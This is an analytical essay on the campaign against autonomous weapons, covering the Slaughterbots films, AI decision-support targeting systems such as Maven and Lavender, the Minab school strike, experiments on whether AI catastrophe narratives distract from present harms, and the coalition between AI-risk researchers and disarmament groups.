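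Some people who believed the threat was real wanted something other than a treaty. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who also develops cheap autonomous drones, wrote on Lawfare that he feared "the slaughterbots are coming" and wanted the government to fund research on defences quickly. The engineer Robert Marks, writing in Mind Matters, agreed that the weapons were "not science fiction" and concluded that the West should keep developing military AI. Both found the weapon believable, but that belief can lead people to support an arms race as easily as a ban.

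### How diplomats reacted

On 17 November 2017, at the end of the meeting, its Indian chair, Amandeep Gill, told reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." The Verge's *Inside the United Nations’ effort to regulate autonomous killer robots* (2018) describes this as an attempt to calm hysteria caused by *Slaughterbots*. But AFP's *Calls mount for action on 'killer robots' after UN talks* (2017), written that day, reports that Gill was answering complaints that the talks were too slow. He did warn against "emotionalising or dramatising" the issue, which may have been a reference to the film. Either way, he was denying a robot takeover, which the film doesn't suggest. Russell had made the film because a defence official responded to him by bringing up Skynet, and four days after the screening Gill was still saying much the same thing.

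Gill made his view of the imagery clearer in an interview with The Verge the next August. When the interviewer mentioned the Terminator and "tiny autonomous drones exploding on people's heads", he replied that neither picture was very helpful. He preferred to talk about the loss of human control, and thought it was a bad idea to base policy on fear. Russell's remedy still relied on fear, only of a different machine, so it couldn't have satisfied Gill.

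The film also did not persuade everyone that the weapons were near. The Russian ambassador complained about science fiction. According to Wareham, Israel cited the weapons' "futuristic nature" that same week as a reason to proceed slowly, while the United States and Britain thought it too early for a ban.

Three more countries, Brazil, Iraq and Uganda, called for a ban that week, bringing the total to 22. The film probably didn't prompt Brazil or Iraq to do so. Both announced their positions in the debate on the morning of the first day, when the film had been online for only a day, and governments usually prepare such statements in advance.

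### The sequel

The Future of Life Institute released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, shortly before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. The institute used it to call for the prohibition on targeting people that the ICRC had recommended, a more precise demand than in the first film. It also answered critics of the first film by saying that "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". By then it was using the word for any AI weapon that selects and kills people without human intervention. The critics had meant swarms of tiny drones that massacre civilians, which had not appeared.

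Jones counted over 10 million views in about three weeks and thought the film was well placed to influence delegates at the conference. TNW (2021) called its images of mass executions at polling stations "nightmarish", but also saw bleak prospects for meaningful limits because of the consensus rule. Tegmark told TNW that the strongest military powers had the most to lose from cheap weapons that anyone could copy. His argument didn't change the result of the conference, whether or not the governments concerned heard it.

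### What view counts can't show

Nobody seems to have published a study of how *Slaughterbots* affected viewers' opinions or any government's policy. The view counts are decent evidence of attention, but one person can account for several views and another may have stopped after a few seconds. The counts also can't be used to tell how many viewers were policymakers, what viewers believed beforehand, or whether they came away thinking that such weapons existed, that they were decades off or that the film was just entertainment.

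The nearest experiment, *Let’s Get Reel*, is on a different subject. It compared ways of presenting a foreign-policy scenario to survey respondents, and an AI-generated video changed their policy preferences no more than a long written version did. Text with pictures had slightly more effect than the video. A professionally made film might have done better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a vivid film persuades people more than an article. *Slaughterbots* did clearly have a wider reach than an article.

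Researchers comparing responses to a *Terminator* still and a photograph of a real weapon could also test Russell's idea by showing *Slaughterbots* to another group and a written description of the same drone to a further group. They should ask participants what governments ought to do about such weapons, and include a treaty, better defences and a bigger drone programme among the possible answers.

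## Whether robot images drew attention away from less visible dangers

In *Slaughterbots*, a drone finds its victim and kills him without any help. In the wars in Gaza and Iran, armed forces have used AI software to suggest what or whom to attack. A person approved the suggestion, and the forces then attacked with an ordinary bomb or missile. This use of AI is harder to film, and some critics of killer robot imagery think the imagery has made it easy to overlook. People who study bias and job losses similarly complain that stories of AI catastrophe draw attention away from harms that have already begun.

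Both complaints combine two claims. The first, displacement, is that worry about robots reduces worry about other things, whether in people's minds or in the budgets and agendas they control. The second, omission, is that people build rules and debates around a lone machine and leave out other systems, which can happen even when everyone involved is worried about those systems.

### From data to an approved strike

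The US armed forces used a decision-support system called the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* and Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describe what it does, in roughly this order:

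1. It collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data on enemy positions.
2. It combines them into a "common operating picture" of the battlefield.
3. It suggests possible targets and helps staff rank them. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude contribute summaries of relevant documents.
4. It identifies the unit best placed to strike each target and proposes a plan of attack, including the munitions.
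5. A person approves the strike, and the unit carries it out.

Staff do this by clicking and dragging in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Albergotti compares choosing targets in it to ordering a takeaway.

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first figure works out at one target every 86 seconds, but this isn't how long anyone spent on each decision, because many people were working at once and planners had chosen some of the targets long before. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that officers had very little time to review the intelligence. He said it was becoming harder to ensure "meaningful human control" over what they hit, which is the campaigners'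 standard, although their treaty would not cover the system he was applying it to.

Israel's Lavender system produces lists of people. Yuval Abraham revealed how it works in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, using the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) and the business magazine Fortune (2024) summarise his report. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many supposed characteristics of a militant they had. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and at one point the list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people. Its training data included some civil defence workers, so the system may have learned to score people like them as militants.

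The officers said the army knew that Lavender was only 90% accurate. If that means one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 would have included about 3,700 people who weren't militants. Even so, early in the war the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why the system had chosen someone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man. That check could catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a man wrongly scored as a militant. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks.

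The Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. This doesn't quite contradict the officers, because people can carry out a required check in seconds. The Conversation also cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence office said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

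Fortune could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully assess such claims unless the army opens up its systems. It concludes from the available evidence that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

### Why the definition leaves these systems out

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. An officer who approves a name on Lavender's list is taking such an action, even if the approval takes 20 seconds. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research group at Utrecht University, therefore classes Lavender as a decision-support system. The table compares both systems with the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia.

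| | What suggests the target | What a person does | What strikes | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in Zaporizhzhia | Software on the drone | Launches the drone | The same drone | Yes |
| Lavender | Scores calculated from personal data | Approves a name, reportedly in about 20 seconds | A bomb | No |
| Maven | Software, alongside older target lists | Reviews and approves a strike | A missile or bomb | No |

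The definition depends only on whether a person acts, regardless of how good that person's judgement is. An army could therefore keep a system outside a treaty on autonomous weapons by adding an approval button, even if the system does almost everything else. Meaningful human control depends on whether the officer understood what the approval would do, but the Campaign applies that standard only to weapons.

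The omission is real, but killer robot imagery is only one possible cause. The definition also covers landmines, which look nothing like the robots in that imagery. A program that ranks targets is hard to describe as a conventional weapon, and software like Maven also does ordinary staff work, such as calculating how much fuel a mission needs. States would have had these difficulties even if the Campaign had used a different name.

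A better argument for blaming the imagery is that it focuses attention on the absence of human control. A film robot chooses its victim and shoots by itself, so the obvious remedy is to put a person back in charge. Human Rights Watch likewise worried in *Losing Humanity* about weapons with a human "out of" the loop. Someone who sees the danger this way may stop worrying once a human is in the loop. Lavender had humans in the loop, and some of them described themselves as a "rubber stamp". The films plausibly encouraged this way of thinking, although military lawyers could have reached it without them.

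Leaving decision-support systems out may also have been sensible. The United States and Israel already rely on this software in their wars, and a treaty that also regulated how they plan air strikes would have been even harder to negotiate.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts differ somewhat. The US military has not officially accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, but Just Security identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which no other country in the war is known to operate. A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have already chosen, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the strike.

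The first reports mostly indicated that AI was not at fault. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably a common human error. Albergotti's sources agreed. They said the school stood in a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list American planners had compiled over decades. Analysts missed the new walls and separate entrance visible in satellite images. They also missed, or failed to record, public information about the school, including its entry in Iranian business listings. Albergotti thinks AI would have been less likely to make this error, since comparing old and new images or searching the internet could have prevented it.

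Later reports put more of the blame on haste and on the software. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings included alerts in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the military missed the note, partly because its computer systems weren't connected.

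In September a Bloomberg investigation of the Minab school strike identified outdated intelligence, reliance on AI, a rushed process and drastic cuts to the teams that protect civilians. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike* reports these findings, along with a UN inquiry's view that the attack may have been a war crime. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) attributes similar conclusions to Pentagon investigators and includes Palantir's response that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, so the public has to rely on leaks and Palantir's own account.

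These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Analysts seem to have recorded the building wrongly, or failed to update the record, before the war. A fast, partly automated process then failed to catch the mistake. Software could have contributed to that failure without choosing the school. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. He thinks AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error.

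"Reliance on AI" is still the vaguest item on Bloomberg's list, and nobody outside the investigation can say whether a slower process would have spared the school. American forces have also made terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. After Minab, the US command for the region tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to include verifying intelligence.

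### Where people looked after the strike

People suspected targeting software almost at once after the Minab strike, which is the opposite of what we would expect if worry about robots had displaced worry about software. Albergotti describes critics as eager to blame AI in the days after the strike. Within about two weeks, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress had written to the defence secretary with questions about the use of AI in Iran. A public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon had already put military AI in the news, which probably made the suspicion more likely. The "killer robots" slogan may even have helped draw a little attention to software, since The Conversation's headline about Lavender refers to "killer algorithms".

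If attention went to the wrong place after Minab, it probably went to AI. The rush to blame AI could have distracted people from an out-of-date database and the loss of staff whose job was to protect civilians, which are even duller subjects than targeting software. Crootof wanted people to blame the Pentagon, but an article about AI killing schoolchildren has less room for the Pentagon's staffing decisions.

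Targeting software is also hard to see for reasons unrelated to films. Albergotti's article appeared under an illustration of a drone, although a cruise missile had hit the school. O'Connor's has a photograph of a man looking at Maven on a screen, which is accurate but unlikely to catch many people's attention.

Even the armed forces may not know whether software played a part in a strike. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in air strikes, investigated a death in a wave of American strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A military spokesperson said they could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Campaigners may therefore be unable to establish that a decision-support system was involved in a death.

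### "Digital dehumanisation"

A journalist exposed Lavender, and reporters worked out what went wrong at Minab. The Campaign's network deserves little credit for either discovery, but it had not ignored the underlying problem. For several years it has used the term "digital dehumanisation", which Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* defines as reducing people to data, which is then used to make decisions or take actions that harm them. Lavender's score from 1 to 100 fits that definition almost exactly.

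Campaigners were using the term well before +972 published its investigation. In November 2021, Amnesty International (2021) launched a social media filter called Escape the Scan to show what killer robots might soon be able to do. Its adviser Verity Coyle warned of a "nightmare scenario" in which drones choose their own targets, and of a society that reduces people to "data points". The same publicity therefore included both the frightening images and the broader theme.

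The theme of digital dehumanisation was partly a response to the charge of science fiction. In February 2023 the coalition launched a series on the theme, hosted by a member of Soka Gakkai International (SGI), a Buddhist organisation. According to SGI (2023), the series aimed to present the issue as part of present-day reality instead of an abstract future problem. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) reports that the theme was also central to a conference in Costa Rica that month, attended by 68 campaigners from 29 countries.

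Campaigners then applied the idea beyond weapons. Isabelle Jones, the coalition's outreach manager, connected it with facial recognition and predictive policing in *Digital Dehumanisation*. Stop Killer Robots' *A global push* adds border control and warns about biased data in all these fields. Another post from Stop Killer Robots places autonomous weapons at the extreme end of a range of digital harms and argues that the campaign can make people aware of the others. The series also featured "Killer AI", a story by the group Visualizing Palestine.

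This is good evidence that the slogan didn't stop campaigners from noticing dangers other than robots. It is weaker evidence that they made other people notice, because it consists mostly of the coalition's descriptions of its own work. Campaigners' attention to data also didn't change the treaty they wanted, which would still not cover a system like Lavender.

Human Rights Watch's title also keeps the robots at the centre. If digital dehumanisation "paves way" for killer robots, the robots are still the main danger and data processing is a step towards them. But data processing was already a danger to the men on Lavender's list. A theme that extends from air strikes to smart homes may attract allies, but it doesn't give diplomats a definite rule to negotiate. The Campaign would need a separate demand about decision-support systems, such as a minimum standard for how officers check a target.

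### The charge against catastrophe stories

The best-known version of the charge about AI was a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that *The Washington Post* reported a week later that critics thought people worried about extinction obsessed over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". Such critics want people to consider harms including biased decisions, misinformation, deepfake pornography and lost jobs.

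A committee of the British House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article also accuses wealthy countries of trying to minimise future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and cites misinformation in Kenya as a harm that predates today's language models.

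Most of these critics object to talk of catastrophe whether or not a robot illustrates it. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an academic who comes closer to criticizing the imagery. The academic said that writers on superintelligence tell "wonderful stories", which make the subject very easy to discuss, but that the greatest risk may be somewhere else. Others interviewed for the study said that films and books distract the public from what the technology can currently do.

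*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds each doubtful. In one version, talk of catastrophe increases hype and investment in AI, which then distracts from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the fear and the investment, without either causing the other. More investment also needn't distract anyone from harms such as bias.

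Another version of the charge is that talk of catastrophe gives technology executives a bigger role in the debate. The article grants that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms. But it questions whether talk of catastrophe made them prominent, and notes that companies also worry about immediate harms because those can damage their brands. The charge therefore needs more evidence than its supporters usually offer, though it may still be true.

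### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested directly whether narratives about existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from February to June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

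In each experiment, one group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw headlines about AI's immediate harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing style.

Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they said whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised this question might confuse an outcome's likelihood with its impact, so the second study asked separately about likelihood over the next ten years and impact. The third study asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

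The headlines about catastrophe led readers to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, which tests whether they drew attention away from those harms. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted these values upwards because they ran many tests. A result below 0.05 usually counts as statistically significant.

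| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If reading about catastrophe displaced concern about immediate harms, that concern would fall. Six of the seven changes are increases, although only one of these is significant. The one fall was in the second study, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the likely impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance. The larger third study did not replicate it. Its figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes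 a fall of 0.42.

The article's title is a little firmer than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi describe as "mixed" for immediate harms. They find no consistent evidence of distraction. A large effect on the average reader looks unlikely, but catastrophe headlines might make other harms seem slightly less serious.

People in every group in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. If catastrophe stories had been drawing attention away from other worries for years, one would expect people to rate catastrophe higher, at least among those who had just read about it.

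The experiments did not include pictures, so they can't show how readers would have responded to the same headlines beneath a picture of a metal skeleton. Participants also answered soon after reading and could give every danger a high rating. A harder test of displacement would make them choose, for example by dividing a fixed budget among catastrophe, bias, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which also forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

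### Later work

The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* welcomed the result and drew the stronger conclusion that worrying about one danger usually goes with worrying about others. The increase in the first study supports this, but it was weaker in the third. The experiments are better evidence that the worries don't compete much than that they reinforce each other. The post also objected that Hoes, when announcing the paper, had contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". She used the science-fiction label even while announcing that the two kinds of worry can coexist. In the University of Zurich's announcement, she said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

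Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that warnings of extinction haven't mobilised the public for long because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect the warnings with their own lives. Concern about AI rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's view that nearer harms matter more to most people. But the study compares how well messages work, and a message about extinction can be weak without reducing concern about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that run campaigns or want to influence AI policy, so they have a practical interest in finding a message that works.

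Nobody seems to have repeated the Zurich experiments since. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review of research on humanlike AI, still calls the question contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's work with that of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The review treats the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but not against an effect on institutions. It also suggests that describing AI as humanlike could add to any distraction by making speculative minds vivid, but says researchers have yet to test this.

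### Newsrooms, funders and legislators

Robot images could take coverage and funding away from less visible dangers even if no ordinary reader becomes less worried about them. A survey participant can worry about one more danger without worrying less about the others, but editors have limited front-page space and foundations have limited money. A frightening new subject may also bring in journalists and donors who had no interest in AI before, so the less visible dangers might not lose coverage or funding.

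In May 2023, leading AI scientists and chief executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war in a statement that was followed by a burst of coverage about catastrophe. To test whether such coverage drew journalists away from bias, misinformation and job losses, researchers could compare newspapers that gave the statement a lot of space with similar ones that barely mentioned it. Counting articles on those subjects before and after the statement would be simpler but wouldn't prove much, because ChatGPT had come out only six months earlier and increased coverage of AI generally. Researchers should measure both the number of articles on each subject and its share of the news. If coverage of bias doubled while coverage of catastrophe grew tenfold, bias would have a smaller share of the news but twice as many articles.

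Grant records could show whether foundations that began to fund work on catastrophe cut their other AI grants or spent new money. Researchers could also compare legislators' hearings and draft laws, and ask staff which proposals they dropped for lack of time. The House of Lords committee is a small counterexample to the idea that attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to other dangers. It considered catastrophe unlikely but possible, and still listed cyberattacks, disinformation, terrorist content and child abuse material as nearer threats.

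Omissions from AI policy need a different test, because a law can leave out a harm that everyone involved has discussed. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Hoes and Gilardi cite, distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, in which an advanced system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. Rules that apply only to the most powerful models might help with the first and miss much of the second. Researchers would have to look at why the drafters chose that scope to find out whether the image of a single machine, such as Skynet, was responsible. The drafters may instead have wanted to spare small companies the paperwork.

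The same applies to weapons, and the Geneva talks produced extensive written records that could show why decision-support systems were left out. If some delegates proposed covering these systems and others refused because software isn't a weapon, the treaty's remit would explain the omission. If hardly anyone raised them until journalists wrote about Lavender, the image of a lone killer robot would be a more likely explanation.

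## Whether the images brought useful allies together

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of ICRAC, told Carpenter that campaigners against autonomous weapons chose early on to keep to weapons law and avoid arguing that arming machines was a step towards Skynet. This suited their audience, because a CCW delegate who thinks a machine takeover is nonsense can still want someone held responsible for a wrongful killing.

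But the Campaign's arguments didn't address a takeover. If a shared, vivid threat was going to unite people who worried about one with the disarmament groups, it would have to come from the name and the films. In 2019, when several of the best-known people who warn about AI risk had supported a ban for four years, the Campaign still told delegates that it wasn't worried about killer robots running amok.

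### The open letter of 2015

These people had given their support in an open letter, which Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, presented on 28 July 2015 at a large AI research conference in Buenos Aires. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits Russell with the idea, and Tegmark (2015) writes in *Open letter on AI weapons* that the Future of Life Institute helped organise the letter.

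By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). The researchers included at least 14 current and past presidents of professional associations, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and 21 of his colleagues. People concerned with catastrophe signed too. *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, lists two of the centre's founders as signatories, along with three of its advisers, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell.

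The letter's signatories didn't have to agree about superintelligence to sign it. The text, which Stop Killer Robots (2015) reprints, never mentions Skynet, human extinction or killer robots. The signatories warned that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades" and that if one major power pushed ahead, an arms race would follow. The weapons would then be cheap enough to reach terrorists and dictators. The letter's most vivid image is of a rifle. The signatories expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", which was the campaigners' own standard.

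Editors put the robots back in. The Conversation's *Open letter* (2015), which prints the whole text, has "killer robots" in its headline.

One of the signatories' reasons does relate to the imagery. They wrote that most AI researchers don't want others to "tarnish their field" by building weapons and so provoke a public backlash. Russell made the same point on the radio. He described sentry robots in Korea's Demilitarized Zone that can track a person from two miles away and can be switched to fire without human approval. According to GBH, he called the idea of robots hunting people "repulsive" and said it could turn the public against AI research in general.

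The films may have helped to recruit researchers by giving them a bad reputation to escape. A computer scientist whose work appears in the newspaper under a picture of the Terminator's metal skeleton has a good reason to say publicly that he doesn't want to build one. But the signatories also compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and those scientists seem to have opposed the military use of their own fields without needing films to persuade them.

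Personal contact is another explanation. Russell had heard from Human Rights Watch and addressed the CCW before the letter came out, and roboticists such as Noel Sharkey had been involved from the start.

### What each side gained

The letter gave campaigners publicity and an answer to the charge that autonomous weapons were science fiction. The people who write the software can say with more authority than a disarmament group when it will be able to pick out a person in a crowd. But their authority didn't persuade everyone. In 2017 the Russian ambassador dismissed the weapons as science fiction in response to a presentation by Russell.

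The Future of Life Institute's earlier open letter, in January 2015, had referred in general terms to AI's "great potential". Calling for a weapons treaty gave the institute a specific demand to make of governments, a forum in which to make it, and partners who had won treaties before.

Later appeals also involved companies. In 2017 the founders of more than 100 robotics and AI companies wrote to the UN about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the institute launched a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge meant turning down work, whereas the 2015 letter had required very little of researchers because only governments can conclude a treaty.

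The two groups kept their separate reasons. In 2015 the Campaign mostly argued that machines couldn't follow the laws of war, while the letter was mainly about an arms race. They could work together because both arguments supported a ban, and neither group had to adopt the other's view of the future.

### Should people worried about catastrophe work on weapons?

Many people concerned with AI risk thought autonomous weapons deserved little of their time. Turchin reports that some of them called *Slaughterbots* a distraction from what they saw as the real danger, an AI system that improves itself without limit. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute had the impression that effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort will do the most good, also gave autonomous weapons little priority. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about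 autonomous weapons* (2020), he gave them three reasons to reconsider.

One argument is that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most tasks. In both cases, countries that fear falling behind have a reason to neglect safety, and the danger comes first from the systems' incompetence and later from their competence. International bodies that write rules for AI tend to leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part. Aguirre thought the weapons offered the easiest available "win", because most AI researchers opposed an arms race and no strong interest group was yet pushing for the weapons.

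One commenter doubted this, writing that defence companies could start to push for the weapons and that agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. The commenter thought countries could more easily practise reaching agreements on civilian AI or supercomputers. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone cared enough about those subjects for an agreement to prove much.

The sceptic's forecast has been more accurate. By November 2026 the Pentagon had an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the conference in Geneva had agreed only to keep talking until 2028. If autonomous weapons were the easy case, this is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a treaty on advanced AI. The failed effort can still inform work on such a treaty, because it has at least shown what happens when any government can veto the result.

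Aguirre's second reason is that some autonomous weapons could be weapons of mass destruction, which he defines as weapons that let one person kill many people without commanding an army. He assumes that a small drone costs $100. If half of the drones fail and delivery doubles the price, each death costs $400 and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million, while nuclear weapons cost billions to develop. Turchin's conditions for a global catastrophe are stricter and include a price below $1 per drone. Turchin also thinks swarms are unlikely to threaten humanity's survival by themselves. The two estimates are compatible, because an attack can kill 100,000 people without endangering the species, but effective altruists who care mainly about extinction would find Turchin's figure more relevant.

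The third reason is that autonomous weapons could make a nuclear war more likely. Two armies' machines might react to each other too fast for anyone to intervene, and each side would want its own to be unpredictable to the enemy. Aguirre cites estimates of roughly 0.5% to 20% for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and assumes it would kill between 1 and 7 billion people. Raising the chance by a tenth would then kill between 500,000 and about 150 million more people on average.

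The sceptic replied by estimating how many lives the weapons might save. About 87,000 people a year were dying in wars involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over thirty years. The table shows how much the weapons could raise the chance of nuclear war before they caused more deaths than they prevented.

| Chance of nuclear war without the weapons | Deaths in such a war | Chance at which the lives saved are cancelled out |
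|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 billion | 0.565% |
| 5% | 3 billion | about 5.02% |
| 20% | 7 billion | about 20.01% |

On most of these assumptions, a tiny increase in the chance of nuclear war is enough, which favours Aguirre. But nobody can measure a change of 0.02 percentage points, or even say with confidence that the chance would rise. The sceptic thought clashes might escalate less often if fewer soldiers died at the start.

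None of the three arguments depends on frightening robots. Aguirre wrote that the issue was "not simply concerns about soulless robots killing people", and effective altruists would probably have distrusted an appeal based on those concerns. Some distrusted even these arguments. On LessWrong, where *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* also appeared, a commenter objected that the institute took for granted that some law would help. The commenter thought people had always been too eager to solve problems by regulation, and that nobody had shown more regulation would work here.

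By 2024 some AI researchers had the opposite complaint. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons had received little attention compared with superintelligence, although they are nearer in time and require fewer assumptions about future technology. They also worry that military interest will restrict the free exchange of ideas in their field. That researchers still had to make this case nine years after the 2015 alliance suggests that it had not firmly joined the two subjects.

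### The risk of antagonising the military

AI risk groups may one day need armed forces to cooperate with them, since a military could build a dangerous system or refuse to let anyone inspect one. Aguirre had heard people argue that campaigning against autonomous weapons would antagonise the American government and reduce campaigners' influence on other matters. He called this "terribly misguided". He thought that a treaty would serve American security, that military planners were making mistakes because they heard too little from AI experts, and that the US military was too large and varied to have a single opinion of anyone.

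Aguirre had pointed out that nobody serious wanted the United States to give up the weapons while its rivals built them. The sceptic answered that campaigners would in effect bring this about by stigmatising the weapons in the popular imagination of English-speaking countries before there was an agreement. American voters can pressure their government in a way that Russians can't, so a successful scare could hold back only the United States.

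Most Americans dislike autonomous weapons, but their government has so far rejected a treaty. The objection would be stronger if the "killer robots" slogan had been more effective.

### The Pope and the Red Cross

In August 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, renewed their joint call for a treaty. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*). In the passages Silverman quotes, they used the term "autonomous weapon systems", while Stop Killer Robots used "killer robots" in the headline when it announced the appeal on its website.

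The imagery can't have attracted the ICRC to autonomous weapons, since the association with science fiction helped keep it away from the subject in 2009. The ICRC took up the subject because it works on the laws of war.

On 30 October, the day of an AI conference in the Vatican, Pope Leo XIV said that AI must be "disarmed" and urged the governments due to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz* reports. He also asked for international oversight of AI at the conference, and said that a reliable system was worth more than a very powerful one whose consequences nobody could foresee or control.

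That sentence could have come from someone worried about AI risk. Leo therefore joined the two subjects, which the Campaign had kept apart, through human responsibility. The line "machines are tools, not persons", quoted in *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (Constantin, 2026), is close to a rejection of the films. Skynet is frightening because it has plans of its own, whereas Leo, at least in these remarks, worried that people would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves.

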